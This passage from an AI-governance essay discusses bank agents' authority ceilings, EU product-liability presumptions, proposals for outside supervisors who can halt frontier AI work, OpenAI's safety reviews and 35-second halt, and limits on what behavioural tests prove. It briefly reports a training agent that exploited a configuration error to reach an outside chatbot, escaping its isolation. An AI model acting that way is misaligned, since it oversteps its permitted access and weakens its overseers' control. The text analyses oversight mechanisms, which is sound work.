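To test the ceiling, researchers would need data from many banks on what each agent can do, what the bank allows it to do, and what share of its past decisions the bank can reconstruct. Han suggests checking whether the committees that approve models grant more authority as the models become more capable, even when the evidence the bank keeps stays the same. If they do, the prediction is wrong. Researchers could also test it when a supplier withdraws an old model, since affected banks would then reduce their agents' authority if the prediction is right. The tax is easier to measure. A bank could run the same system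 with full and with minimal record-keeping and compare the speed, cost and range of tasks.

A failed prediction would not refute the advice. The Post Office relied on Horizon for years more than its evidence could justify, so institutions can exceed the ceiling. Han's claim that they *should* not exceed it depends on the harm that follows when they do.

### Presumptions against the party that withholds

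The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) shifts part of the burden of missing evidence to manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. Claimants must still normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

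Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage;
- technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

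When a claim is excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions, but they will usually need evidence.

A record that was never made can also count against the manufacturer. According to the directive's preamble, a product breaches safety requirements if it cannot log its operation as EU or national law requires. This will matter more for high-risk AI systems from December 2027, when the AI Act's logging rule starts to apply.

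The presumption reduces what a company can gain by withholding records. Suppose a claimant seeks €200,000 from a company that would have a 30% chance of losing if it disclosed its records. The company would then expect to pay €60,000. If withholding the records left the claimant with only a 10% chance of winning, the company would expect to pay €20,000, so it would withhold them. If withholding them instead leads to a presumption that raises the claimant's chance to 80%, the company would expect to pay €160,000, so it does better to disclose. A company whose records would give the claimant more than an 80% chance of winning would still save money by withholding them, but much less than without the presumption.

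Deleted evidence is a harder case because Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a log erased on schedule is no longer at its disposal. The claimant might still benefit from the presumption for complex cases. The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs, since they can generally face claims for ten years after a product goes on the market and may need the logs in their defence.

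The welfare claimant would probably gain little from the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a lost benefit. It also applies mainly to the software's manufacturer, not the agency that used it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

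An agency could adopt a similar rule for its own decisions. If it could not show what the official saw before stopping a payment, it would restore the payment until someone decided the case again. Some people would temporarily receive money they were not entitled to, but an overpayment is usually cheaper to correct than an eviction caused by a stopped payment.

A presumption settles who pays without establishing what happened. A careful manufacturer that loses its records in a fire may have to pay for a defect that never existed. That outcome is easier to justify if the manufacturer could have kept a second copy than if nobody could have recorded the missing fact.

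### Someone who can say no

Compensation comes too late for irreversible harm. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on who can stop a system before the harm occurs. They want frontier developers to say publicly who can halt their work. Any answer must include at least a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything or tested a stop should say so.

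The first proposed measure is to name a decision-maker for every consequential decision, including the early choices that make a release hard to avoid. Before anyone acts, a record would set out the evidence, who challenged the decision, what they said, and whether the company could still reverse it. The public would see a summary that names the decision-maker and keeps critics' names confidential. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, so that it would not keep running after people forgot what it was for.

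The second measure is to place an outside supervisor in each company with the power to halt work. Embedded evaluators such as METR have access but no such power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay supervisors from a fund that all the companies pay into, and give them a fixed route for taking a concern to senior staff, then the board and finally an independent body. The supervisor could stop a company from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated environment.

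Under the third measure, the company would publish two figures for each generation of model. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope the team set in advance. The company would also publish a rule on which checks must be finished before it takes the next major step.

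Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months and each review takes six. After two years, it will have built six generations, and a single review team will have reviewed three. More teams could clear the backlog, but the first review would still end two months after the second generation was ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings carried forward in this way "review debt". They do not treat the ratio between build time and review time as a measure of safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality.

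The case for these measures rests mostly on analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, which Rosenbacke and colleagues chose themselves. The list includes some failures. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, Swiss supervisors used many of their broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that governance theory does not prove their measures will work. They also disclose that three of them develop tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

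### OpenAI's reviews and its 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes arrangements that meet part of this standard. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. At later stages, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters.

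OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research models. Its *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The halt happens in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop into each program.

An incident on 20 September shows that the switch may account for little of the delay in stopping a job. An agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A halt that takes 35 seconds saves little time if people need hours to decide. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that teams should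 pause work if they could not clear a warning within 30 minutes. If that rule covered the September job, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that kind of warning.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

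| What Rosenbacke and colleagues want | What OpenAI has described |
|---|---|
| A named person responsible for each major decision | An internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions |
| An outsider who can halt work | Outside testing of the most capable models before release, with decisions to halt made inside the company |
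| Published times for building and for checking | A 35-second halt time and the timeline of the September incident |
| A stop that someone has used or tested | A two-week pause in some training announced in August, and a wider pause from 20 September to 1 October |

The division of responsibility in the first row comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting. The pauses are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI can stop its own work, but weaker evidence that it would stop if its leaders disagreed with the warning, since nobody outside the company could overrule them.

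### Capping what a behavioural test may prove

A safety review can still pass a model on evidence that does not support the conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to state what behavioural tests can establish and to require different evidence for claims the tests cannot establish. Under such rules, a developer could still cite a long run of clean tests as evidence of a low failure rate in similar cases, but not as evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

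For harder claims, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe of the model's internal activity, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the refusals depend on them, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat these tests in a secure enclave, apply minimum pass marks that the developer could not lower, and publish the result even if the check failed. They think some of this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

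They would reconsider if behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before models went into use. Until then, a cap would stop regulators from accepting a weak proof, but regulators would still have to decide what to do with a model whose safety nobody can prove. They could set an authority ceiling, for example by letting companies sell the model for drafting text but forbidding them to run it as an unsupervised agent.

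### Who pays for the checks

OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the computing being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a "severe efficiency tax" and predicts that new companies will find it harder to compete. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervision services and lighter rules for less capable systems, but they accept that the largest companies will still absorb the costs most easily.

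The cost of complete records is a stronger objection to uniform rules than to a ceiling on what an agent may do. A small bank that cannot afford complete records can still use an agent to prepare payments and have its staff send them. The bank loses some speed, but its customers do not bear a risk that it did not pay to monitor.

### Competitors that keep going

A company that stops alone may lose its position while the others continue. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but Fortune (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing releases or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

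Rosenbacke and colleagues try to reduce this problem by asking companies at first only to publish who holds which powers, their two clocks and their rule for finishing checks, none of which requires a company to slow down. A contract giving outsiders the power to stop work would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. A company could still withdraw or move the work to a country the contract didn't cover, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect lasting supervision to need a law. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety rules and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors, but this support requires little of the company until the rules exist.

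Liability has an advantage here because it depends on where a product is sold. A manufacturer outside the EU faces the same presumptions as a European one if it sells the same product in the EU, so neither gains by keeping worse records. But product liability does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it will not restrain a rival government.

Governments that cannot verify a promise can limit what they give up in return for it. A state might accept a cap on one type of weapon if it could survive the other side secretly cheating, but refuse a broader ban if cheating would leave it exposed. Such agreements would be narrow, but they would give governments a reason to develop better inspection, since each improvement would let them safely agree to more.

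### When the rule produces only documents

Any rule that rewards records will encourage organisations to produce them, whether or not they are useful. Han calculates the value of an explanation by multiplying the share of the decision process that the records cover by how faithfully they reflect what happened. Records that cover half the process with a faithfulness of 0.8 score 0.40. Records that cover 90% with a faithfulness of 0.4 score 0.36, so the more extensive records are worth slightly less.

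Numerical targets can fail in the same way. In one of Han's experiments, a small language model assessed the same 32 credit applications repeatedly and approved all of them every time, including 12 that the older credit-scoring model had refused. A bank that measured only repeatability would have given it a perfect score.

Companies could manipulate the two clocks as well, by starting the building clock late or defining the review too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep both clocks and the original timestamps. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends counting how many planted errors human reviewers find, a measure that is harder to satisfy with documents alone.

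### Systems too useful to switch off

A right to stop a system is of little use if stopping it would do more damage than letting it run. The bank in the payment example would need about 48 people working seven hours each to check a day's 2,000 payments by hand. If it has dismissed most of its payments staff, switching off the agent could leave customers without their wages. Managers would then have a strong reason to raise the limit even though the logs were still broken.

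The bank can prepare for this while it still has a choice. Ten trained people could process 420 payments a day by hand, so the bank could decide in advance which payments come first and rehearse a shutdown every few months. Lowering the limit in steps also helps, because managers are more likely to accept a partial restriction than a complete stop.

OpenAI's pauses are a limited guide to this problem because Control Room stops research models, and customers can wait for research. But halting a model that hospitals and banks already use would interrupt their work within 35 seconds too, even if no one was ready to take over.
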